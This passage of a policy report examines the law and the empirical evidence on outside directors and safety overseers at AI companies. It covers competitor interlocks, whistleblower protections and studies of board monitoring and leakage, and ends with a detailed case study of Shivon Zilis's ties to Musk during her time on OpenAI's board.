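The ban applies to anyone who is a director or board-appointed officer of two competing corporations at the same time. It covers only corporations whose capital, surplus and undivided profits (roughly, the money invested in them plus the profits they have kept) exceed a threshold that changes every year and was about $51 million in 2025. The ban does not apply if either company's competing sales are below about $5 million or below 2% of its total sales, or if each company's competing sales are below 4% of its total sales. Two large developers selling rival AI models would be unlikely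 to qualify for these exceptions.

Companies can also become competitors after a director joins, and the law then generally allows a year to end the interlock. Eric Schmidt was Google's chief executive when he joined Apple's board in 2006. Google then released Android, a phone operating system that competed with the iPhone's, and announced an operating system for computers. Schmidt began leaving parts of Apple's board meetings, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigated the interlock. He resigned in August 2009. Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, said that Schmidt would have had to miss even more of the meetings and would have been a much less effective director.

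Schmidt's resignation shows the drawback of managing a conflict by asking a director to leave the room, though it does not show that he misused Apple's information. An AI safety overseer with a job at a competitor might have to miss discussions of unreleased models, where an overseer is most needed.

Section 8 of the Clayton Act generally bars a person from serving as a director or officer of two competing companies, but it doesn't mention observers. In January 2025, the FTC and the Justice Department argued that companies should not be able to avoid the ban by sending an observer instead. They made the argument in a lawsuit involving OpenAI and Microsoft, which had held an observer seat on OpenAI's board. Companies can point to the statute's wording in reply, and the question remains unsettled.

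Section 8 covers corporations engaged in commerce and has no express exemption for nonprofits. But if a nonprofit owns an AI business through a subsidiary, it is unclear whether a seat on the nonprofit's board counts as a seat on the subsidiary's, so someone who also sat on a competing developer's board would be taking a legal risk.

The ban misses many of the ties that align an overseer with a competitor. It does not cover a competitor's ordinary researchers, large shareholders who hold no position there, or its executives' spouses. For these people, the main safeguards are the duty of confidentiality and the general antitrust rules against competitors sharing sensitive information. The company can also decline to appoint them.

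### Who protects a director who goes public

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report certain breaches of EU law they learned about through their work. It expressly covers members of a company's administrative, management or supervisory body, "including non-executive members", and people whose work for the company has ended. From August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends the directive to reports of breaches of the act itself.

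To qualify, a director must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true. The director can report inside the company or go straight to a public authority. Before going to the press, the director must usually have told an authority and seen no appropriate action within the time allowed, normally three months. Exceptions include an imminent or obvious danger to the public and a real risk that the authority would suppress the report. A director who meets these conditions is not liable for breaking confidentiality if they reasonably believed that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach.

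Two of the tests from the start of this report, who receives the information and whether the overseer tried other channels, therefore have close equivalents in EU law. The test of purpose does not, because the directive's preamble describes a whistleblower's motives as irrelevant. A director aligned with a rival who reported a genuine breach to a regulator, hoping to hurt the company, could still be protected. This seems sensible, because the public benefits from learning of the breach whatever the director's reasons. But the protection would not cover product plans included in the report that weren't needed to reveal the breach.

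The directive protects reports of breaches, so it may not protect a director who reveals dangerous but lawful conduct. Member states apply it through their own laws, and it is uncertain how much it would help if a Delaware company sued its own director in Delaware.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, protects a narrower group of people than the EU directive. It prohibits developers from retaliating against employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. SB 53 is broader than the directive in one respect, because employees do not need to show that the danger is illegal. But it does not protect an independent director,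 who has no job at the company and so is not an employee.

SB 53 does help directors find out about problems. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally, and must share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least quarterly. They need not share a report with a director accused in it. The reports give safety overseers a source of information that the chief executive does not fully control, though overseers may struggle to find legal protection if they disclose what they learn outside the company.

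Some federal rules protect individuals in general, including directors. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a person is not liable under trade secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. A Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule prohibits anyone from obstructing a report to the agency about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. A director could rely on the SEC rule to report an AI company that falsely told investors it had finished its safety tests. Neither rule gives a director the right to keep the seat or protects a leak to a newspaper.

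The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill US senators introduced in 2025, would protect people who report AI dangers as well as violations of law. But it is written for employees and contractors, so an independent director would have trouble relying on it.

Fioravanti wrote that his Delaware ruling should not be read to mean that directors may never disclose privileged material. He gave the example of a director who discovers a possible crime and feels compelled to contact law enforcement. He did not say what would happen to a director who reported a danger that was not a crime.

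### After a director leaves

A director who leaves the board, voluntarily or not, loses the statutory right to inspect records but must still protect confidential information learned on the board. A former director may still be able to get older material in a lawsuit. In a 2023 case that Fioravanti discusses, other investors had removed a venture capitalist from a company's board, but his funds could still obtain the legal advice he had been entitled to see as a director.

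Confidentiality does not prevent a former director from criticising the company using public information, as former OpenAI directors have done. A non-disparagement agreement, a contractual promise not to criticise the company, could prevent this. An employee may sign one to keep severance pay or shares. An independent director usually has less to lose by refusing, unless the company offers something else in return, such as a promise not to sue. Anyone appointing a safety overseer could ask the company to agree at the outset not to seek a non-disparagement agreement.

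A former director who receives a subpoena, a legal order to testify or produce documents, cannot refuse to answer merely because the information is confidential or because a private contract forbids disclosure. The judge can restrict who sees sensitive material. Legal advice has stronger protection, which belongs to the company, so a director cannot give it up on the company's behalf.

A competitor with a valid legal claim may obtain in court information that its ally on the company's board could not lawfully hand over. The competitor must persuade a judge that the information is relevant, and the company can object before anyone discloses it. These checks make testimony a fairer way to expose wrongdoing than a private leak, but testimony usually comes months or years later, too late to stop the release of an unsafe model.

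### Which uses of a seat are lawful

The table shows how these rules apply to a director of a Delaware AI company if US law governs and the director has signed no special agreement.

| What the director does | Likely legal position | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the raw results of a safety test | Permitted | The request relates to the director's role |
| Criticises the chief executive to shareholders without revealing secrets | Permitted | Directors may dissent |
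| Briefs the shareholder that appointed them | Usually permitted | The shareholder must have had the right or the votes to appoint them, and must keep the information to itself |
| Describes a training method to a competitor | Forbidden | It breaches the duty of loyalty and may break trade secret law |
| Sits on the boards of two large competing developers | Forbidden | Section 8 bans the interlock even if no secrets pass |
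| Tells the SEC that the company misled investors about safety | Permitted | The company may not obstruct the report |
| Tells a regulator about a danger that breaks no law | Unsettled | Most protections require a suspected violation |
| Gives confidential safety records to a journalist | Probably forbidden | No general US protection for directors covers it |

Dangers that break no law are likely to matter most for AI, because legislators have regulated only some of the ways a model could cause harm. A director of a public benefit corporation could argue that warning a regulator about such a danger serves the company's stated purpose. A nonprofit's director could make a stronger argument, because that director owes loyalty to the mission. The company could answer that its board, not one director, decides how to pursue the stated purpose.

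The duty of confidentiality forbids unauthorised disclosure, so a company that wanted effective oversight could have its board authorise safety overseers, before appointing them, to report specified dangers to a named regulator. The board could limit the permission to test results and incident records, which would let overseers report a danger without exposing product plans to competitors.

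## What statistical studies of company boards have found

Nobody has done a statistical study of outside overseers at AI companies. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, too few for a useful comparison, and their unusual boards have short histories. But economists have studied the boards of thousands of companies in other industries, and their results give some idea of how accurate the economic models' predictions are. Most of these studies measured profits, share prices, executives' pay or patents, and none looked at safety.

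Comparing boards is difficult because companies choose their own directors. A company in trouble may add outside directors to reassure investors. If its profits then fall, the outsiders will look harmful even if they did their job well. The most convincing studies therefore use rule changes that forced some companies to alter their boards while similar companies could leave theirs alone.

### Why outside directors help some companies and hurt others

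Between 1999 and 2003, Congress and the US stock exchanges introduced rules requiring listed companies to have fully independent audit committees and, later, a majority of independent directors on the whole board. Many companies already complied, but the others had to add outsiders whether or not they wanted them. *When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) compared how the two groups performed between 2000 and 2005.

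On average, the extra outsiders made no clear difference. Duchin and colleagues found a pattern only when they took into account how hard it was for an outsider to learn about each company. They judged this from financial analysts' profit forecasts. They counted a company as hard to learn about if few analysts followed it, or if the analysts disagreed with each other and were often wrong.

*The Puzzle of Independent Directors* (Tung, 2011) reports the size of the effects associated with a 10% increase in the percentage of independent directors, as shown in the table. Tobin's Q is the market value of a company's assets divided by the cost of replacing them.

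| Measure of performance | Quarter of companies with the cheapest information | Quarter with the costliest information |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | 1.3% higher | 1.7% lower |
| Tobin's Q | 8.1% higher | 15.8% lower |
| Annual stock return | 3.8% higher | 2.4% lower |

The direction of these results fits Harris and Raviv's model, in which outsiders should not control a board if insiders know far more than they do. The size of the effects is harder to believe. On a board of ten, a 10% increase means about one extra outsider at most, and it would be surprising for one person to reduce a company's value by nearly a sixth. The estimates also assume that the new rules affected the two groups differently only through their boards. But companies that had avoided independent directors may have differed in other ways that mattered after 2002, when Congress also tightened the rules on accounting.

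An AI company seems hard for outsiders to understand, since it keeps its training methods secret and few outsiders could judge them anyway. This might suggest that outside overseers would do more harm than good. But Tung pointed out that directors have much better access to a company than analysts do, so a board may understand its company even when analysts don't. He also noted that companies' own guidance influences analysts' forecasts.

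The effort directors need to get information can also change once outsiders join the board. Armstrong concluded in *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?* that companies can alter their transparency to suit what a particular board needs to know. Automatic reports of test results would therefore make information easier for an AI company's overseers to get and harder for the company to hide.

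Duchin and colleagues also checked whether the directors' expertise explained their results. It made no significant difference whether a director had financial expertise, held an academic post or worked as an executive or consultant elsewhere. Tung took this as a sign that outside directors matter more as monitors than as advisers. The finding is weak evidence against appointing safety experts, though, because none of these categories identifies people who can judge whether a safety test was any good.

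### Independent directors with ties to the chief executive

Tung notes that eleven of Enron's fourteen directors were independent when the energy company collapsed in an accounting scandal. One explanation for such failures is that the usual definition of independence covers financial and family ties but little else.

Tung describes a 2009 study by Hwang and Kim that tested this idea on Fortune 100 companies, among the largest in the US, from 1996 to 2005. They checked whether each director shared any of five ties with the chief executive: a university attended at about the same time, military service, a home region, an academic discipline or an industry. They counted a director with two or more of these ties as socially dependent on the chief executive.

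Boards where most directors were independent in the ordinary sense did not pay chief executives significantly less than other boards did. Boards where most directors were also socially independent of the chief executive paid $3.3 million less, compared with average pay of $12.8 million. Chief executives were also less likely to leave under socially dependent boards. Hwang and Kim considered whether these companies needed friendlier, more helpful boards, but the extra pay was followed by worse results, which suggests weaker monitoring. Tung's main reservation was that the study did not control for some other influences, such as whether the chief executive had helped to choose the directors.

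An AI safety researcher could easily count as socially dependent under this definition. Someone who studied computer science and worked at AI laboratories would share two ties with any chief executive who had done the same. Companies that want an overseer with technical knowledge may therefore get someone inclined to give the chief executive the benefit of the doubt. The definition also doesn't account for overseers aligned with a rival, who could share a discipline and an industry with the chief executive and still want the company to fail.

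Donations can create ties too. Tung recounts a 2003 Delaware case in which Oracle, a software company, asked two of its directors, both Stanford University professors, to decide how to handle a shareholder lawsuit against other directors. They had to investigate, among others, a fellow Stanford professor and two men who had given the university millions of dollars. The judge doubted their impartiality and let the lawsuit continue, although Tung thought they could have counted as independent under some definitions. A court might have similar doubts about a safety overseer whose research institute depended on donations from the founders of an AI company or of a competitor.

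### What close monitoring costs

Directors who monitor hard may do other parts of their work less well. *The costs of intense board monitoring* (Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2011) studied this among companies in the S&P 1500, an index of listed US companies. Boards do much of their monitoring through three committees, which check the accounts, set executives' pay and nominate directors. The paper classed a board as monitoring intensely if most of its independent directors served on at least two of the three.

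An early draft of the study, *Killing the Goose that Lays the Golden Egg?* (Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2009), measures the effects in 10,636 annual observations of companies from 1998 to 2006. About 12% of the companies changed their chief executive in a typical year. Intense monitoring raised that chance by about 1.5 percentage points. A substantial fall in the share price, relative to the market, raised the chance by 3.3 points at companies whose boards monitored intensely and by 1.2 points at others. Boards that monitored intensely were also less likely to overpay the chief executive, and their companies' accounts showed fewer signs of manipulation.

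The same companies made worse acquisitions. When they announced an acquisition, their shares did about 1.5 percentage points worse than those of other buyers. Intense monitoring was also associated with lower company value, by about 2 percentage points for companies that needed little strategic advice and about 12 points for companies that needed a lot. In the final version, Faleye and colleagues added that companies whose boards monitored intensely were less innovative. *The Costs of Intense Board Monitoring* (2010), a summary of their work, explains that they measured innovation by research spending and patent quality.

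They offered two explanations for these harms, with different implications for safety overseers. One is that a chief executive who doesn't trust the board to be supportive may choose safe projects over risky research. This is close to Adams and Ferreira's model, in which a strict board hears less from the chief executive. If this explanation is right, adding a strict overseer would do the company some harm however the board divided its work.

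The other explanation is that directors who spend more time in committee meetings have less time to advise. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Trouble With Too Much Board Oversight* reports that, in a random sample of 40 large companies, the three committees met 12 times a year on average in 2000 and 19 times in 2011. The 2009 draft gives this explanation some support, because companies were worth more when they had experienced independent directors who sat on none of the three committees. If time is the problem, a company could appoint extra directors to oversee safety and leave the others free to advise.

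Committee work may interfere with monitoring. *The Changing Nature of Corporate Board Activity* raises the possibility that independent directors who spend more time on committees made up only of independent directors have fewer opportunities to question managers. A safety committee that met without the company's executives could have this problem, unless it regularly invited them to meetings.

Unlike Duchin and colleagues, Faleye and colleagues had no rule change to use for most of their comparisons. Companies decide which directors sit on which committees, and a board that sees trouble coming may assign more of them to monitoring. Some of the poor performance could therefore be a cause of the monitoring rather than a result of it. Faleye and colleagues made statistical adjustments for this, but such adjustments rarely remove the problem completely.

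Lower company value is also not always bad for the public. *Is There a ‘Dark Side’ to Monitoring?* (Goranova, Priem and colleagues, 2017) studied mergers and acquisitions from 1997 to 2006 and linked closer monitoring to smaller losses but also to smaller gains. An investor who owns shares in many companies can absorb a few bad deals and may prefer to keep the chance of large gains. People who worry about an AI model causing a disaster would give up some of the best outcomes to avoid the worst, so they would want a board to make the company more cautious. They would have more reason to worry if the loss of innovation extended to safety research, which is often uncertain and slow to produce results.

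### Share prices that move before the news

The best statistical evidence on leaks concerns activist hedge funds, which buy shares in a company and press for changes such as cost cuts, a new chief executive or a sale of the company. Managers often settle with a fund by giving its candidates seats on the board. Like Andrew Teno, who passed Illumina's secrets to Carl Icahn, these directors are designees with a sponsor who can make money from what they know.

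US listed companies must announce important events in a public filing called Form 8-K. If nobody outside the company knows the news, the share price should react when the filing comes out. If the price starts to move earlier, in the same direction as the eventual reaction, some traders may have known in advance. Researchers call this early movement information leakage. If bad news takes a share from $100 to $90, and $3 of that fall came before the filing, leakage on this measure is 30%.

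Prices sometimes move early by chance or because investors guess correctly, so one early move doesn't prove a leak. In *Activist Directors and Agency Costs* (2019), Coffee, Jackson and colleagues studied about 635,000 of these filings by 7,799 companies between 2000 and 2016, along with 475 settlements between companies and activist funds. They matched each company that took on a fund's director with similar companies that had not, and compared how leakage changed in the two groups. For example, if leakage rose from 20% to 50% at companies with an activist's director and from 20% to 24% at the others, the difference would be 26 percentage points.

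Coffee and colleagues found a difference of 25 to 27 percentage points. The rise was abrupt and began after the new director joined. They saw the same pattern when the fund got only an observer's seat. Trading in options, which let investors bet on a price with little money, also increased in a way that suggested inside knowledge.

The rise in leakage came from directors who worked for the funds, and about 70% of the funds' groups of candidates included such an employee. Directors with a background in the company's industry, nominated by the same funds, did not bring the same rise. In *What Happens When an Activist Goes on the Board?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), Coffee and colleagues reported that some activists' directors were not linked to more informed trading, which they called possibly their most surprising finding.

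Most of the settlements did not restrict what the new director could share, and leakage was concentrated in these cases. Investors seem to have taken this into account. When a company announced a settlement, its shares gained about 2% more than expected over five days if the agreement restricted information sharing, and about 0.4% more if it did not.

In a discussion of the study, Becht (2019) offered another explanation. Activists often push companies towards mergers, and share prices tend to move before merger announcements whether or not an activist is involved. The new director may therefore change the kind of news a company produces without leaking any of it. Becht also suggested that managers could be tipping off friendly investors to win their support against the activist. He pointed out that the study has no direct evidence that the funds' employees leaked anything. Coffee and colleagues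 drew no conclusions about who was trading or whether it was legal.

Becht's explanation does not easily account for the results on confidentiality agreements, because it is not obvious why a promise of secrecy would make a company announce fewer mergers. But companies that insist on such a promise may be better run, or may be dealing with a less aggressive fund, so the agreement itself might not have stopped the leaks. It would be a mistake to attribute the 25 to 27 points to disloyal directors alone.

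Activists can share information without a board seat. *Shining a Light in a Dark Corner* identifies institutional investors who seemed to know of an activist's plans before the activist filed them publicly. An activist benefits from tipping off such investors because they can buy shares early and later vote for the activist's candidates. An overseer with allies outside an AI company might likewise share information with them to build support for a policy change, and might not consider it a leak.

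Directors designated by activist investors may cause harms besides leaks. The Strategic Management Society's *Activist board members can be a boon for shareholders in the short term* summarises research by Connelly, DesJardine and colleagues, which found that these directors often benefit shareholders but tend to make managers more short-sighted, and that reports of harm to other groups increase. Designees therefore seem able to change what a company does, at least when a powerful investor backs them. A safety body would hope its designees had the same influence and used it for safety.

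### Directors whom competitors share

Shared directors are common among large US companies. In the early 2010s, nearly 85% of S&P 1500 companies shared at least one director with another company in the index, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Interlocking Directorates, Competition, and Innovation*. Most of these links are legal because the companies do not compete.

Cabezon and Hoberg (2026), in *Leaky Director Networks and Innovation Herding*, studied 4,260 companies between 1990 and 2019 and found that board links between direct competitors were surprisingly common, despite the ban on interlocks in section 8 of the Clayton Act. In markets where competitors shared many directors, companies tended to pursue the same innovations, their products became more alike and they eventually performed poorly.

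Cabezon and Hoberg tested whether secrets were spreading by tracing technologies through the text of companies' annual reports. Technologies reached competitors faster where the networks of shared directors were dense. This finding bears more directly on the fear about rival-aligned overseers than share-price evidence does, because it concerns what companies know how to make. It also counts against the idea that competitors mainly use shared directors to avoid competing, because avoiding competition should have raised their profits.

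Competitors in fast-moving fields might copy each other and also recruit the same few experts as directors, so copying and shared directors could occur together even if the directors kept every secret. Cabezon and Hoberg addressed this problem using two outside changes. In 2004, ISS, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, introduced a rule on directors who sit on several boards, which changed how closely competitors were linked. States also began, at different times, to let companies adopt waivers that free directors from having to offer the company certain business opportunities first. Companies' innovation and then their financial performance declined further after they adopted waivers, according to an account of the research by Virginia Tech (2025).

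Cabezon told the university that the waivers were meant to help startups attract talented directors but "opened the door to broader information leakage". He also said that shared directors can help companies in the same sector that do not compete directly, because each can learn from the other without losing customers to it.

These findings concern networks, so they do not show what any particular director did. Much of the leakage may have been unintentional. A director may pass on an idea without remembering where it came from, and someone who joins an AI company's board in good faith could do the same. The study also misses technologies that companies never mention in their annual reports, and these probably include an AI company's most valuable training methods.

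Investors lose from any leak to a competitor. The public might gain if the leak were a better way to test models for dangerous abilities, but might lose if it helped a careless competitor build a more powerful model. The board could authorise overseers in advance to share specified test methods, just as it could authorise reports to a regulator.

### Workers on German boards

The workers' representatives on German supervisory boards have interests that partly conflict with the owners', because workers want higher wages, which come out of profits. Owners might fear that these representatives would use inside knowledge to bargain harder, or obstruct decisions until they got their way.

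*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) tested these fears using a German reform from August 1994. Before the reform, every German stock corporation had to give workers at least a third of the seats on its supervisory board, as the researchers explained on VoxEU. The reform exempted new corporations with fewer than 500 employees, but not existing ones, so two similar companies founded a few months apart had permanently different boards. The study compared companies founded before and after the reform. It also looked at limited liability companies, which the reform did not affect, to check that nothing else had changed for companies founded around that time.

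*Labor in the Boardroom* found that workers' seats had no effect on wages or on workers' share of the company's income, and did not lead owners to invest less. NBER's *Worker Representation on Company Boards Raises Investment* (2020), a summary of an earlier version of the study, reports that companies with workers on the board had 40 to 50% more long-term capital, such as buildings and machines. The published version makes the weaker claim that workers' seats increased investment "if anything". The 2019 version also found less outsourcing and a moderate shift towards skilled workers, with no clear effect on profitability.

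One reading is that directors with opposed interests are less dangerous than owners fear, because they sit with the other directors for years, see the same figures and may come to agree on what the company needs. Another is that a third of the seats is too few to win anything the majority opposes. The lack of any effect on wages fits both readings. The changes in outsourcing and investment, if real, suggest that the workers' directors had some influence, but in areas where owners had less to lose by agreeing.

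If a safety overseer's position is similar, the overseer might win changes that cost the company little, such as better record-keeping, but lose when a safety measure threatens a large product launch. A minority of seats might then not be enough to stop dangerous releases, though the overseer could still be useful in smaller ways.

The comparison is weaker for overseers aligned with a competitor. Directors who represent workers usually lose their own jobs if the company fails, so they have a strong reason not to damage it, whereas a competitor's ally may gain from the failure. Jäger and colleagues also did not measure leaks, and a company's secrets are much more useful to a competitor than to the company's own workers.

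German workers have other ways to be heard, including elected works councils in individual workplaces, so board seats may have added little. Jäger and colleagues found no larger effects on wages in industries where works councils were more common, or where companies earned unusually high profits. They took this to suggest that their findings may apply in countries with different institutions. Most of the companies they studied, like OpenAI and unlike those in the S&P 1500, were not listed on a stock market. But they were mostly small and had separate boards for managing and supervising.

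### What carries over to AI companies

The finding most relevant to AI companies is that outsiders' effect depends on how much they can learn about the company. AI companies are hard to understand because they are technically complex and secretive, and adding outsiders does not change that. An AI company that wants useful overseers would do better to decide which records they will receive, and who will help them interpret those records, before deciding how many seats to give them.

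Leakage occurred when hedge funds' own employees joined boards but not when their other nominees did, so an overseer's current employer seems worth checking. By analogy, a safety charity's nominee who does not work there may be a smaller risk than one of its staff, and a competitor's employee would be a much larger risk than either. The analogy is loose, because a charity does not trade shares and its staff may have no reason to pass on commercial secrets. But it suggests that excluding every candidate proposed by an outside group would be excessive.

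Measures based on profits and share prices are much less useful for judging safety. Suppose that 100 AI companies each appoint an overseer who delays a release, which costs each company $1 billion. If each release had a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm to the public, and the delay removes this risk, each overseer prevents $5 billion of expected harm, five times the cost of the delay. A study of company value would record only the 100 losses of $1 billion, so the overseers would look like a bad investment. Even a study that counted public harm could easily miss the benefit, because there is a better than one in three chance that none of the 100 releases would have caused a disaster.

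Leakage would also be hard to measure. Coffee and colleagues needed public share prices, which a privately held company does not have. If Anthropic goes public, researchers could check whether its share price moves before its announcements, but with only one company they would have almost nothing to compare. A leak to a competitor might not move the share price.

Researchers could learn more from records of what companies did about safety. They could measure how often a company ran the tests it had promised, how long warnings took to reach the board and how often the board changed a decision because of them. There are too few companies for statistical analysis, so this would produce detailed case histories. The fullest so far is OpenAI's, because litigation has made public much of what its directors knew and said.

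## Directors and observers tied to OpenAI's rivals, 2017 to 2024

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, left its board in 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, accusing them of betraying the nonprofit he had helped to fund. The trial, held in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026, made public years of private messages, including some between Musk and Shivon Zilis. Zilis, who worked for Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, sat on OpenAI's board from 2020 to 2023. Of the known directors of AI companies, she comes closest to what managers might fear, a director who informs for a rival.

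### Musk's own conflict of interest

Musk had a competing interest while he co-chaired OpenAI because he also ran Tesla, which was developing AI for self-driving cars. In June 2017, Tesla hired Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI's team, to lead that work. The Verge counted this as the only success among Musk's repeated attempts to hire away OpenAI's researchers.

Musk was also one of OpenAI's largest donors, giving about $38 million, including quarterly payments of $5 million, according to the January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw). In 2017 the founders agreed that donations would not pay for the computing power they needed. By OpenAI's account, Musk wanted to be chief executive of a new for-profit company, own most of its shares and initially control its board, and he withheld funding during the talks. When the others refused his terms,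 he proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla. They refused that too, and he resigned from the board in February 2018.

When Elon Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, OpenAI said he wanted to avoid conflicts with Tesla's AI work (Huddleston, 2018, *Elon Musk Is Leaving the Board of an AI Safety Group*). The conflict was real, but OpenAI's explanation left out the fight over control of the organization.

Musk could pressure OpenAI because it depended on his money, and Tesla could hire away OpenAI's researchers. Neither required confidential information from the board, so a duty of confidentiality would not have protected against either.

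### Zilis before she joined the board

Zilis began advising OpenAI in 2016. Local News Matters reported from the trial that Brockman had offered to make her chief operating officer, but OpenAI had no products yet, so she offered to work ten hours a week for free instead. She met Musk through OpenAI. According to Lopatto, who covered her testimony, she also worked for him from 2017, on what she called his "entire AI portfolio: Tesla, Neuralink, and OpenAI". Neuralink is Musk's brain-implant company.

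OpenAI's other founders knew that Shivon Zilis worked for Musk and used her to reach him. In September 2017, when Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI, Brockman and Altman assured him through her that they were happy to keep the nonprofit structure. Hinchliffe (2026), in *Shivon Zilis was caught between Elon Musk, OpenAI, and motherhood*, quotes her explanation that the founders were "kind of bad at speaking together sometimes". In a text published by Tech Emails, a collection of lawsuit documents, Altman also asked her whether he should tweet something nice about Musk.

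In February 2018, around the time Musk left the board, Zilis texted him to ask whether she should stay "close and friendly" with OpenAI "to keep info flowing" or start distancing herself. She added that the "trust game" was about to get tricky and asked how to do right by him. Gold reports in *How a mother of Elon Musk's children became a key witness* that Musk wanted her to stay close and friendly, and told her he planned to try to recruit several OpenAI employees to Tesla.

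These texts are the best evidence that Zilis was an informant. She saw her access to OpenAI as something she could use on Musk's behalf, and he wanted her to keep it while he tried to hire OpenAI's staff. But she was an unpaid adviser when she wrote to him and did not become a director until two years later. (In the ruling, the judge mistakenly calls her a board member when describing the 2017 emails.) Musk also had a legitimate reason to want news of OpenAI, since he had agreed to keep donating and advising.

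After Musk left, Zilis did pass information to him and to Sam Teller, another of his employees. But Altman also kept Musk informed, sending him draft terms for OpenAI's new for-profit subsidiary in August 2018 and a draft of the public announcement in March 2019. Musk considered investing but declined, saying he was "supportive in spirit". Zilis could add what the founders thought in private. In 2018, for example, she wrote that Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, another founder, thought Musk "really hasn't done his homework" on AI. Such remarks might be useful to a recruiter, but they are not trade secrets.

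### Zilis as a director

Altman invited Zilis to join the board in 2020. Altman knew about her work for Musk, but Brockman testified that he did not learn of their personal relationship until later. Zilis and Musk had had a brief romantic encounter years earlier. In late 2020 Musk offered to be a sperm donor for her, and she had twins by IVF in 2021. She had signed an agreement to keep his identity confidential, which conflicted with her fellow directors' interest in knowing it.

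She told Altman and Brockman in July 2022, after a news outlet warned her it was about to publish the story. The board discussed whether she should stay and decided that she could. Brockman said this was because she had described the relationship as platonic. That may have been accurate at the time, but it was a weak basis for the decision. The board had little except her word to go on, and a director can share secrets with a friend as easily as with a lover. The children also gave her a lasting tie to Musk, whatever she felt about him.

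Zilis testified that she did not discuss her OpenAI work with Musk after she became a director. Asked about divided loyalties, she said that her allegiance was to the best outcome of AI for humanity. OpenAI's lawyers alleged that, while still on the board, she knew before the public did that Musk planned to launch a competitor. Gold thought the evidence showed that Zilis had effectively served as a conduit between Musk and OpenAI's leaders until 2023, a period that includes her time on the board. However, a go-between can carry messages that both sides want delivered without revealing anything the board discussed.

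If OpenAI's allegation is correct, the problem was what Zilis withheld from OpenAI. A board would want to know that a wealthy former co-chair was about to start a competitor and recruit its staff. In 2023 she texted a friend that she had to resign because Musk's "effort has become well known". She seems to have already known about the effort, but the text doesn't show for how long. She also wrote that when the father of your babies starts a competitor and will recruit from OpenAI, "there is nothing to be done". She was sorry to leave, and her friend suggested that Musk put her on the new company's board instead.

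Zilis's vote on Microsoft's investment does not fit the idea that she was serving Musk's interests. In January 2023, Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion in OpenAI and received wider rights to its technology. Zilis voted for the deal. Musk later said that this was when the other founders "stole the charity", and at the end of the trial his lawyer argued that the deal differed from earlier ones in its size and in the rights it granted, as Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman* reports. Musk attacked the deal after the vote, so her vote does not prove that she would have defied him. But a director who wanted to hold OpenAI back to help a future competitor would have had good reason to vote against the funding.

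Some signs also suggest that Zilis took monitoring seriously. Altman and Brockman had financial interests in Helion Energy, a company trying to generate power by nuclear fusion, and OpenAI considered a large agreement to buy energy from it. The two men disclosed their interests and did not vote. Zilis still thought the proposal was "super out of left field", because Helion had not shown that its technology worked at scale. It was one of several incidents that made her worry about Altman's candour. An overseer should have such doubts, but her testimony about them does not establish that she changed the board's decision.

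Musk's messages offer weak support for her claim that she kept board business from him. In late 2022 he texted Altman that he was "disturbed to see" OpenAI valued at $20 billion, and called it a bait and switch. If Musk had had a source on the board, he probably would not have been surprised, although he may have exaggerated his surprise to make a point.

The documents prove that Zilis kept Musk informed before she became a director, and that she later hid an important tie from the board. They don't prove that she leaked what she learned as a director, but the messages can't rule it out either. OpenAI was still pressing Musk and Zilis to hand over more of their communications in October 2025, according to MLex's *Former OpenAI board member Zilis releases chats with Musk* (2025), and two people who are raising children together can also talk without leaving any record.

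### How OpenAI used her messages in court

Musk mainly claimed that OpenAI and its leaders had misused donations he gave for a particular charitable purpose (breach of charitable trust) and had unfairly kept the benefit of those donations (unjust enrichment). OpenAI denied that it had promised to remain a nonprofit forever, and argued that Musk had sued too late because he had known about its for-profit plans for years. The time limits depended partly on when he knew, or should have known, what OpenAI was doing, so what Zilis had told him mattered.

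OpenAI (2025) asked the court to end the case without a trial, relying mainly on Musk's testimony and on documents that Altman had sent him. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused because the evidence on what Musk knew was disputed, though she noted that "those close to Musk received intel on OpenAI's plans".

At the trial, OpenAI's lawyers used information that Zilis had kept passing to Musk as evidence against him. One of them, Sarah Eddy, questioned her about documents showing that Musk knew about the for-profit subsidiary, and had her confirm that she had voted for the Microsoft deal. Another, William Savitt, pointed out that Musk had not objected when he heard about the for-profit plans, according to AIChief's *Musk asked Shivon Zilis to stay 'close and friendly' with OpenAI*, a repost of The Verge's live coverage.

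This gave both sides an unusual interest in whether Zilis had leaked. The more she had told Musk, the stronger OpenAI's argument that he had sued too late. Musk said he had discovered the full extent of the wrongdoing only in 2023, which would be harder to believe if a director had been briefing him since 2020. Her testimony that she had kept board business from him therefore helped his case, and she had been a plaintiff herself until she withdrew before the trial. These are reasons to treat her testimony cautiously, but they do not show that it was false.

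On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that both claims had been filed too late. A third claim, that Microsoft had helped OpenAI to breach the trust, failed as a result. The cut-off dates were August 2021 for breach of trust, August 2022 for unjust enrichment and November 2021 for the claim against Microsoft. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge adopted its findings and dismissed the claims, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports.

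Jurors were to skip the other questions on the verdict form if they found that the claims had been filed too late. They never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, and nobody asked them whether Zilis had been loyal as a director. They gave no reasons, so it is impossible to tell how much weight they gave her messages.

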